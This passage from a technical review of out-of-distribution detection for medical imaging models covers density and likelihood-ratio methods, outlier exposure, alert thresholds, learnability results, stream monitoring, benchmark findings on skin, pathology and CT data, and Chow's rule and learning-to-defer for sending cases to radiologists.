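Real images are much more complicated, and the team's derivation was an approximation for a simplified version of Glow. But it correctly predicted that greying an image would raise its density. By the same reasoning, a density model could score a washed-out film from a bedside X-ray machine as more normal than the films it was trained on. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of image generator, could also fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images.

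One possible fix is to flag images with unusually high density as well as those with low density. Li and colleagues agree that being typical matters more than having high density, but point out that "typical" can be defined in several ways, which can lead to very different detectors.

Another fix is to compare two densities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), so a low density under the familiar data isn't enough to show that x is unfamiliar. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in familiar patients and 2 in unfamiliar ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A density detector flags a value of −3 because it is rare among familiar patients, even though it is about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. Using the exact density of the familiar patients gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while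 using the ratio gives 0.92.

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is a principled method, not just a patch for density models. I think the mathematics supports them, but the numerator requires a model of unfamiliar cases, which a hospital doesn't have.

### Training with example outliers

Developers can supply stand-ins for the unfamiliar cases. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed, they add a large collection of unrelated images to the training data and teach the model to be unsure about them. The quantity that training tries to minimise is

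average of −log p_y over familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k over outliers,

where p_y is the share for the right label, K is the number of labels and λ sets how much the outliers count. With three labels, an outlier with shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 adds a penalty of 1.41. The penalty is smallest, at 1.10, when all three shares are equal. After training, the detector can simply use the largest softmax share.

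Training with outliers often works very well on images that resemble those outliers. Liu and colleagues further trained their network with outliers from a very large collection of web images. The share of unfamiliar images that got past the detector fell to 9% with outlier exposure, and to 3% with a version that pushes the energies of familiar images and outliers apart.

The results depend on the choice of outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third label, "other". It handled bottles and cans well, since they look like cups, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method struggles when the familiar images are very diverse or the abnormalities are subtle, and that random everyday photographs weren't very informative for spotting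 defects in manufactured goods. Cat photographs would probably be equally unhelpful for finding tumours that look like pneumonia.

Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, it improved detection of most new classes but lowered the network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A pneumonia model trained this way could be better at flagging an unknown disease but worse at reading films from a new scanner.

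### Thresholds and rare cases

All these methods produce a score, and developers have to choose a threshold for flagging an input. They usually set it using familiar cases, because unfamiliar ones aren't available in advance. For example, if they choose a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar films, the detector will flag 5% of films from ordinary patients even when it works as intended.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar scans but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 95 scans correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so under 5% of its 2,075 flags are correct. The table shows what would happen if the detector made fewer false flags and still caught 95 unfamiliar scans.

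| Familiar scans wrongly flagged | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 2,075 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 194 | 49% |

Even if a detector wrongly flagged only one familiar scan in a hundred, about half its flags would be wrong. In practice, a stricter threshold would also catch fewer of the 100 unfamiliar scans. At the original 20% false-alarm rate, staff would check about 21 familiar scans for each unfamiliar one, and they may well start to ignore the flags.

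The same detector looks much better if a new scanner makes 2,000 of the 10,000 scans unfamiliar. It then raises 1,900 correct flags and 1,600 false ones, so 54% of its flags are correct. Testing it on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which is convenient for researchers, would raise that percentage further.

### When detection can be learned

In ordinary machine learning, a developer with enough examples can usually get close to the best result a given type of model allows. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this is also true of OOD detection. They call detection learnable if some training method, using only familiar data, approaches the best possible detector as the data grow. The same method must work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration.

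Without restrictions on those combinations, no method can. Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in familiar patients, and half of all new patients are unfamiliar. At one hospital the unfamiliar patients all fall between 8 and 10, and at another they all fall between 0 and 2. The best detector flags everything above 8 at the first hospital and everything below 2 at the second, and it misclassifies 10% of all new patients at each. The familiar data are the same at both hospitals, so a developer can't work out which detector to build from those data alone, however much they collect. Flagging both ends would double the error to 20%.

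Fang and colleagues prove that detection can also be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. For standard fully connected networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays technically meet this condition, because each pixel has a limited number of brightness values, but there are so many possible X-rays that this offers little reassurance. Fang and colleagues also find more practical conditions under which detection is learnable, including when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

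Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection is learnable in more cases if the amount of data required can depend on the hospital. They confirm that even under this looser definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases isn't enough. But detection is learnable if unfamiliar cases always lie more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar case. The method accepts a new case only if it lies within τ of a training case, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data cover more of the familiar range. Detection is also learnable when the two groups don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly.

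This helps explain why detectors often do well on tests despite the impossibility proofs. An image of a hand is very different from any chest X-ray, so the gap exists. It gives much less assurance in near-OOD cases, because nothing guarantees a gap between the woman's tumour and the most similar case of pneumonia.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

A hospital wants to know whether a film comes from a different distribution. Softmax and energy scores measure how well the film fits one of the model's labels, while distance methods measure whether its features are unusual. Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither measurement answers the hospital's question, and they argue that better formulas can't change that.

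A network's confidence in its label is an unreliable sign of whether an image is familiar. Networks were unsure about some familiar photographs that contained several objects and so had more than one correct label. Softmax-type scores separated these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about unfamiliar images. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, such scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

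Bigger models and more data improve detection but do not solve the problem. To estimate how well a network's features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both kinds, which no real detector could do. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC on difficult new classes was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. More familiar data can even make ensembles and similar methods worse at detection, because their members disagree less as the data grow, even about inputs that are still unfamiliar, such as a case of a disease absent from the training data.

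A better description of the familiar data can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike. This described the familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better. Lee and colleagues had instead found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than ordinary distance. The example with variances of 100 and 1 shows how they can both be right. Mahalanobis distance is better if the unfamiliar cases lie along the direction with variance 1, and ordinary distance can be better if they lie along the direction with variance 100.

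The only later paper I know of that directly addresses the objection, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), mostly supports it and confirms the finding about the covariance matrix. But it shows that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One widely used test included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Arguably, hospitals need to know whether the model will misread a film, not whether the film comes from a different distribution. Woodland and colleagues took this view and counted a scan as out-of-distribution if the model outlined the liver badly, whatever the reason. Li and colleagues make a related point, that they would often prefer a model that can read images from another hospital to one that only flags them. However, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites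 several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did relatively poorly at detecting the model's errors.

The objection seems right in that a low score from any of these detectors doesn't guarantee that a scan is familiar. The detectors can still be informative, even though they measure something slightly different from familiarity. If a detector catches 40 of 100 unfamiliar scans that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, that may be worth the false flags, provided nobody assumes that unflagged scans are familiar.

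### Monitoring the whole stream of patients

A hospital can also look for changes across many patients. Statistical process control, which factories developed to monitor production lines, does this by tracking a measurement over time and raising an alarm when it moves outside its normal range. The measurement could be the average Mahalanobis distance of each day's films, which the hospital can compute without knowing the correct diagnoses.

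Suppose the distances of familiar films average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a new scanner raises the average to 11. A single film at 11 is ordinary. But if the hospital takes 100 films a day, the daily average has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2, so an average of 11 is five standard deviations above normal. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, here 10.6, which would probably catch the change on the first day.

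Smaller changes call for a method with a memory. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from day to day. If d_t is the number of standard deviations by which day t's average exceeds its normal value, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − 0.5),

and the alarm sounds when S reaches, say, 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps the total near zero while nothing has changed. If the new scanner raises the average only from 10 to 10.2, a typical day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the alarm comes after about ten days. The simple rule would take about 44 days on average to detect the same change.

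*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested this approach on single images and simulated streams. On single images, the approach detected 98% of the unfamiliar inputs in one test on CT scans and another on chest X-rays, but only 85% of children's X-rays mixed in with adults'. In the simulated streams, it detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day, and a switch from chest X-rays to other kinds of X-ray immediately. A change in the angle of CT slices took a few days to detect. These were deliberate changes in simulated data, and a hospital that gradually began to treat more children would be a harder test.

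Stream monitoring can also reveal changes that leave every individual film looking familiar. If pneumonia becomes half as common, the share of films that the model marks as "pneumonia suspected" will fall, and a chart of that share can show the drop. A scanner that produces fainter images could cause the same drop by lowering everyone's scores, so someone has to investigate the cause. A bad flu season could also set off an alarm by raising the share, even with nothing wrong with the model.

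Averaging over many films makes small changes visible, but it also hides a single unusual film. If the woman's film had a distance of 30, it would be ten standard deviations above normal, and a check on that film alone would easily flag it. But it would raise the average of that day's 100 films by only 0.2, well within the usual daily variation.

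## How well detection works on medical images and records

Detectors are very good at catching the wrong kind of image. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), researchers at the company VUNO tested two programs that decide whether an image is a standard colour photograph of the retina. One was a neural network, and the other was a set of decision trees that used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. The 61,143 images also included chest X-rays, brain scans, dental images and skin photographs. Both programs reached an AUROC of 1.000, so a clinic can use a simple detector to keep chest X-rays out of a retinal program. On the smallest versions of the images, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183.

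This test was easy because both programs had trained on examples of the kinds of image they had to reject, and neither had to notice an unfamiliar disease in a genuine retinal photograph. Two of the four collections in the outside test also appear in the list of training collections. Results are much less consistent when the unfamiliar part is a small area of an otherwise ordinary image.

### Ink on skin photographs

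Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detection methods on this harder problem. They trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, using 25,266 skin photographs with no ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested the detectors on photographs that did contain ink or charts. They sorted 11,355 images, nearly all skin photographs, by the colour of the mark, and ran 3,795 settings of the 40 methods across seven benchmarks and three network designs.

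Most methods detected ink marks more easily when their colour was similar to that of the lesions, which are reddish brown on average. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink. Nearest-neighbour distance scored about 0.86 on red ink and 0.70 on green, purple and black ink together. Researchers usually expect the opposite, that an input becomes easier to detect as it looks less like the training data. The team named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people busy with a task overlooked a gorilla.

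Photographs with red charts might have differed in some other way, such as the clinic that took them. To rule this out, the team outlined each chart with software and shifted its average colour without changing its texture or the rest of the photograph. Changing red, orange and yellow charts to black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938. Changing blue, green, black and grey charts to the colour of a lesion raised the AUROC from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore affects detection, but the effect is small for charts.

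The evidence for the larger effect on ink is weaker. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black, and the team didn't recolour the ink. They report that the gap between red and green ink is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000003). That test compared 25 trained networks on the same few dozen photographs, so it shows that retraining the network wouldn't remove the gap, but not that other photographs with red ink would be as easy to detect.

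The Mahalanobis distance can use features from any layer of a network, and the team picked the layer that worked best for each kind of mark. With some other layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A hospital has to choose a layer before it knows what marks will appear, so its detector could do worse than reported here on every colour.

A test on chest X-rays gives better evidence that detection depends on the features the network has learned. The team trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which shows up as a bright region, and then added squares covering 1% of the image. Bright squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest squares to the darkest. When the team darkened the heart in the training images and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, and the AUROC fell by an average of 4.28% from the darkest squares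 to the brightest.

Across the real photographs of skin, when the marks didn't resemble a lesion, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods that use the network's features. It fell by only 1.5 points for methods that use its outputs, but this doesn't make them better. The maximum softmax probability, which is one of them, had an AUROC of 0.57 on charts with colours similar to a lesion's, already close to the 0.5 expected from chance, and 0.55 on the others.

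### A possible cause and two remedies

Anthony and colleagues found that the features that responded most to the colour of a mark tended to lie in directions where the training images vary a lot (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to these directions, so a black mark may move the features a long way without increasing the distance much. This is probably only part of the explanation, because some detectors that run separately from the network showed drops of a similar size.

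The first remedy was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images at random, so that the network would rely less on colour. Heavy variation narrowed the gap between red and other ink from about 15 to 10 percentage points for nearest-neighbour distance, but widened it from 6 to 10 points for another method. Heavy variation also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

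The second remedy worked more consistently. Using photographs with charts, the team found the five feature directions that responded most to colour, and removed them before calculating any distances. When they tested the detectors on photographs with ink, the gap narrowed noticeably for several feature-based methods. The extra computing time was negligible. However, a hospital would need example images with marks of different colours to find the directions, and removing those directions may not help with a mark that is unusual in shape or texture.

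"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Anthony and colleagues defined it separately for each test, for example as any photograph with ink. They argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because anyone who could would already have a perfect detector. They also drew the line between similar and dissimilar colours separately for each test. On photographs of metal nuts, they counted blue ink as similar at a colour distance of 40.9 and black ink as dissimilar at 45.1, with eight photographs of each.

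### From everyday photographs to medical images

Developers often choose a detector because it did well on everyday photographs. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested whether success on photographs predicts success on medical images. They grouped 14 datasets into three benchmarks. In each, a network learned one task and then received images at three levels of unfamiliarity.

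| | Tissue cells | Gallbladder surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find dividing cells | Name the instrument | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal |
| Same labels, different look | Other scanners | Smoke in the picture | Another scanner or type of MRI |
| Near-OOD | Other tumours, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations | Stroke, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

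The team tested 24 methods that work on a trained network without retraining it. The next table shows the AUROCs of five of them on near-OOD images.

| Method | Tissue cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
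| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Methods that use the network's outputs tended to do better on everyday photographs, and those that use its features on medical images. Li and colleagues' finding that simple confidence scores can match the best methods therefore doesn't hold on these benchmarks. ViM, which combines features and outputs, came closest to doing well on both kinds of image, averaging 0.81 on the medical images and 0.72 on the everyday ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less in brightness and have fewer labels, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together, but they leave the cause open.

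The team warns that the strong result in the first row of the table may mislead. The method uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and it learned how much weight to give each layer from examples that included unfamiliar images. It separated unfamiliar tissue from familiar tissue almost perfectly when the species, institution and scanner had all changed, but its performance fell sharply when only the cell type was new. It seems to have detected changes in equipment more than changes in biology. This is a problem because images of an unknown disease usually come from the hospital's ordinary scanner.

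The other figures may be optimistic too, because the team tuned the methods on a separate share of the near-OOD images. A hospital can't tune a method on images of a disease it isn't expecting.

In the surgery benchmark, the network was more confident about some unfamiliar instruments than about familiar ones. Its average confidence was 79% when it labeled a familiar instrument a grasper and 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs. Methods based on the network's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34 on those robotic images, so when comparing one of them with a familiar image, they usually rated the robotic image as more familiar.

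Some far-OOD images were also harder to detect than near-OOD ones. In the surgery benchmark, the AUROC of ViM fell from 0.81 on the near-OOD images to 0.55 on the far-OOD ones. A person could easily tell a bowel polyp from a gallbladder operation, but the network gave polyp images the label "no instrument", which may have been correct, with more confidence than it gave to familiar images.

### Diseases missing from the training data

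The brain scans come closest to the case of the woman with the tumour, because the network had no label for a stroke. Its scores for "normal" were nearly the same on scans with stroke damage as on familiar scans, so confidence-based methods could not separate them. Distance methods did much better on the brain benchmark overall, but the stroke and tumour scans came from different collections than the familiar ones, so differences in equipment may again have made detection easier.

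In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors, including their own, ZIO, on more than 14,700 microscope slides. ZIO uses an existing model that links tissue images with written descriptions. For each known diagnosis, a developer supplies the disease's name and one example slide, and the model turns each into a list of numbers. ZIO averages the two lists and flags a new slide if it isn't close enough to any known diagnosis.

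In the most relevant test, the known diagnoses were the two most common lung cancers, and the unfamiliar slides also showed lung tissue. The table gives AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar slides | ZIO | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancerous changes, such as calcification | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Benign conditions that resemble cancer | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The rare cancers matter most for patients, because a doctor could choose the wrong treatment if the model labelled one as a common cancer. ZIO's AUROC of 0.87 means that if one rare and one common cancer were picked at random, it would score the rare one as more familiar about one time in eight.

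The familiar and unfamiliar slides in this test came from different collections, so ZIO may have picked up differences in how laboratories prepared them. But those differences can't fully explain its success, because it still detected breast cancer with an AUROC of 0.95 and colon cancer with 0.99 when the lung, breast and colon cancers all came from the same collection. A version that scored small patches of each slide did worse, at 0.87 and 0.81. Kahya and colleagues also compared ZIO with 40 other methods and report that it beat them all on average. But they ran those methods on a type of network that researchers don't normally use for this kind of slide data, which may have lowered some of their scores.

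A model that outlines tumours has a similar problem with unfamiliar diseases. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) trained a model to outline lung tumours on CT scans, then gave it scans of patients with other conditions. It outlined at least one "tumour" in about 90% of scans from patients with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and in about two thirds of scans from a kidney cancer collection.

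The detector takes the model's features from the area around each supposed tumour and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. The forest is trained on lung cancer scans and scans of other conditions, and 20 of each kind can be enough. The next table shows how many unfamiliar scans each detector wrongly accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of lung cancer scans. The forest's training data included scans from the first four collections but not the last two.

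| Scans | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 38% | 45% | 20% |
| Chest scans, COVID-negative | 49% | 59% | 33% |
| Kidney cancer | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Healthy pancreas | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Chest scans, COVID-positive | 36% | 96% | 26% |
| Breast cancer | 35% | 10% | 10% |

The Mahalanobis distance rejected about 90% of the breast cancer scans but let through nearly all the scans of patients with COVID-19. A hospital that had tested it only on breast cancer scans would not have discovered this. The random forest was more consistent, although the COVID-positive scans came from the same source as the COVID-negative ones it had trained on. Its figures are also uncertain. For example, the 95% interval around the 33% runs from 20% to 54%.

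The forest did worse than its average on small abnormalities. When the outlined region was no larger than 4.32 cubic centimetres, it missed 69% of the pulmonary embolism scans, 64% of the COVID-positive scans and 9 of the 13 breast cancer scans. Small regions gave it less information to distinguish these scans from lung cancer scans.

The model outlined nothing in fewer than 3 of 98 lung cancer scans but in about a third of the COVID-negative scans. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan flagged every scan without an outline, the forest's AUROC on the COVID-negative scans rose from 0.93 to 0.95. Flagging these scans makes sense only if every patient is supposed to have a tumour, as in treatment planning, and not in screening, where most scans should have no outline.

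Roy and colleagues (2022) used examples of rare diseases to help a model recognise skin conditions it had no label for. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan point out that this approach is practical when the training data contain infrequent conditions that developers can use as outliers. Even if a condition has too few cases to support its own label, those cases can help train a model to recognise that some conditions lie outside its list. It remains unclear how well this works for a disease that resembles none of the outliers used in training.

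Vision-language models, which connect images with text, might reduce the need for such examples because a developer can describe a disease in words. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven medical models of this kind in three fields of medicine. It also tested more detailed descriptions of each condition, which included features such as the organ and the type of lesion. A language model wrote these descriptions and clinicians checked them.

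The richer descriptions helped with some changes in image quality and type. But a peer reviewer noted that the gains weren't consistent across models, and that some versions became worse at rejecting everyday photographs. Ju and colleagues agreed that the gains were uneven and attributed this to the models' specialised medical training, which leaves them less able to recognise ordinary photographs as foreign. A clinic could handle those photographs with a simple check like VUNO's, so this is a smaller problem than missing an unfamiliar disease.

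### Unusual patient records

A patient record can be unusual even if every value in it is ordinary. Two blood measurements, haemoglobin and haematocrit, normally rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and one patient's haemoglobin is 1.5 standard deviations above average while the haematocrit is 1.5 below. A rule that checks each value separately will pass both. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is about 6.7 for this patient. It would be only 1.5 if both values were 1.5 standard deviations above average.

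A distance of 6.7 suggests a laboratory error or a very unusual patient, but a model's prediction for that patient may still be right, for example if the model estimates the risk of a fall and hardly uses either measurement.

The intensive care and falls models in Azizmalayeri's thesis did worse on unfamiliar patients, which is some reason to take such warnings seriously. But even with this difference between groups, a model can be right about many unfamiliar patients and wrong about many familiar ones.

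### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Most of the tests above measure how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs. Failure detection instead means flagging the cases that the model gets wrong. The table shows the difference for an invented hospital with 1,000 films, where the model misreads 5% of the familiar films and 20% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
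| Familiar films | 855 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar films | 80 | 20 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar films, catching 20 of the model's 65 errors but also sending 80 correctly read films to a radiologist. A perfect failure detector would flag only the 65 errors. A paper on OOD detection would report an AUROC of 1.0 for the first detector, even though it would miss more than two thirds of the model's errors.

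Detectors can also miss the unfamiliar inputs that do the most harm. In the skin photographs, purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) between how much each colour lowered accuracy and how well the Mahalanobis distance detected it. That figure is very rough because there were so few ink colours, but it is no reason to assume that the most damaging marks will be the easiest to detect.

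Missing an unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Most detectors in the surgery benchmark had trouble detecting moderate smoke, which was often away from the instruments in the image. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to respond mainly to the instruments and so responded very little to the smoke. If the network still classifies the instrument correctly, flagging the image would only waste the surgeon's time.

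Researchers disagree about how much of this variation a detector should flag. Some argue that a model should handle every covariate shift itself and that detectors should look only for new classes. Anthony and colleagues reply that a mark can hide the evidence a diagnosis depends on. If ink covers a lesion, they want the image flagged even if the model gives the right answer by luck. Gutbrod and colleagues also want detectors to catch small changes in appearance, because medical training data are often too limited for a model to learn to handle them all.

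Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan made the opposite choice for scanners. Their tumour model was about equally accurate across makes of scanner and several other imaging differences, so they designed the detector to flag other diseases but not such differences. This seems right for their model, because flagging every scan from a new machine would add work without preventing many errors. Flagging every inked photograph would be reasonable for a model that loses 20 points of accuracy on them, even though many of its answers would be correct.

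A clinic that has the correct diagnoses for some past cases can compare the model's error rate on flagged and unflagged cases, then work out how many correct answers staff would have to recheck for each error they catch. An AUROC for detecting unfamiliar cases doesn't provide this information.

For conditions on the model's list, failure detection is closer to what the clinic needs. It covers both ambiguous films from the usual scanner and strange ones from a new scanner, and the clinic can test it on its own records. The model's ordinary confidence may be useful for the ambiguous films.

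A failure detector that uses the model's own labels would not help the woman with the tumour, because a low score for her film would count as correct. An OOD detector could flag her film, but the tests on rare cancers and small abnormalities suggest that it might well miss it. The clinic could run both checks, but if each one flags 5% of ordinary films, a radiologist will have to look again at up to 10% of them.

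## Rules for when a model should defer to a person

A hospital that receives scores from a model and flags from a detector still has to decide which films a radiologist should read. The standard approach is to assign a loss to each possible outcome and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

### Chow's rule

A machine should defer when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from deferring. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases.

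In the simplest version, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every deferral a penalty of c. If the most likely label has probability p_max, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p_max, so the machine should defer when p_max is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and a deferral penalty of 0.2, in which the machine answers when the probability of the positive label is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and defers in between.

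In medicine, missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a miss, 10 to a false alarm and 4 to a deferral, to cover the radiologist's time and errors. If p is the chance of disease, clearing the film has an expected loss of 100p and calling disease has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). The model clears the film when 100p < 4, which means p is below 4%, and calls disease when 10(1 − p) < 4, which means p is above 60%. It defers everything in between.

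| Chance of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of calling disease | Cost of deferring | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 4 | Clear |
| 9% | 9 | 9.1 | 4 | Defer |
| 30% | 30 | 7 | 4 | Defer |
| 82% | 82 | 1.8 | 4 | Call disease |

If the model could not defer, it would switch from clearing to calling disease when the probability of disease reached about 9%, where either answer has an expected loss of about 9.1. Deferring would therefore never be worthwhile if its loss exceeded 9.1. If a shortage of radiologists raised the deferral loss to 8, the model would defer only when the probability was between 8% and 20%.

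### When the probability is wrong

The rule doesn't need precise probabilities, because an error changes the decision only if it moves the film across a threshold. A film gets the same answer at 70% as at 95%. But large errors do happen. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and that they suggested using several thresholds tied to the classes.

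At the screening clinic, for example, a score of 0.8 meant only a 27% chance of pneumonia. The model would diagnose pneumonia, with an expected loss of 7.3, when it should have deferred, with a loss of 4. The clinic can fix this by recalibrating the scores.

Recalibration doesn't help with a disease the model has no label for. Suppose the woman's tumour looks nothing like pneumonia and the model scores her film at 1%. Under the rule, clearing the film has an expected loss of 1 and deferring it has a loss of 4, so the model clears it and no radiologist looks at it. If missing a tumour is as bad as missing pneumonia, the true loss is 100. The 1% may even be the correct probability of pneumonia. The rule defers a film when the score leaves doubt about which of the model's labels applies, and a score of 1% leaves little doubt.

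The hospital could lower the threshold until the model deferred her film too. But the model would then defer every film scoring 1% or more, including those of many healthy patients, and the next tumour might score 0.5%.

### A detector as a second gate

A better remedy is to put an OOD detector in front of the cost rule. If the detector flags a film as too unfamiliar, the film goes to a radiologist whatever its score. Otherwise the model clears it, reports disease or defers as before.

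Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 films show a disease the model has no label for, and that the model would clear all 10. It defers 20% of the other 990 films, so its coverage is about 80%. The hospital adds a detector that catches 4 of the 10 and flags 5% of the 990, or about 50 films. The model would have deferred about 10 of those 50 anyway, so the detector sends about 44 more films to a radiologist, including the 4 it catches, and coverage falls to about 76%.

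If the model's answers on the 40 familiar films would have had an average loss of 1, deferring them adds 3 each, or 120 in total. If the radiologist recognises the disease in all 4 of the other films, deferring them reduces the loss by 96 each, or 384 in total, so the detector is worth having. If only 1 film in 1,000 showed an unlisted disease, the expected reduction would be about 38, less than the loss the detector adds. The break-even point is about 3 in 1,000, but a hospital rarely knows how common such films are.

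A separate detector and cost rule can also pass a film that the hospital should defer. Suppose a film has a 2% chance of showing an unlisted disease and, if it doesn't, a 3% chance of showing pneumonia. Both chances are below 4%, so a detector and a cost rule that each use a 4% threshold would pass the film. But the total chance of disease is 4.9%, so clearing the film costs 4.9 on average, more than a deferral costs.

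Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyse this combined problem and argue that using existing methods for each half may be inadequate. They propose estimators that handle both halves together, and report results competitive with the specialised methods for each. In a hospital, the 2% is likely to be the hard part to estimate, because a detector produces a distance or an energy, and turning that into a probability requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar cases.

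### Learning to defer

The simplest form of Chow's rule gives every deferral the same cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version where the cost varies by case, which is more realistic because radiologists find some films harder than others.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule that defers when the model's confidence is low would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the model and the deferral rule together. This training requires past cases that include both the correct answer and the doctor's answer.

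Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = average of (1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × [m ≠ y].

Here y is the correct label, h is the model's answer and m is the doctor's. The deferral rule sets r to 1 if the case goes to the doctor and 0 if it doesn't. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. L is therefore the error rate of the model and doctor as a team. The best possible rule defers a case when the doctor is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the doctor's error rate were the same on every case, this rule would reduce to Chow's rule with a fixed cost.

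The next table shows why one fixed confidence threshold can be worse. The numbers are invented, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so its confidence equals its accuracy.

| Kind of film | Films | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 96% |
| Early pneumonia | 200 | 70% | 60% |
| Bedside machine | 200 | 85% | 95% |

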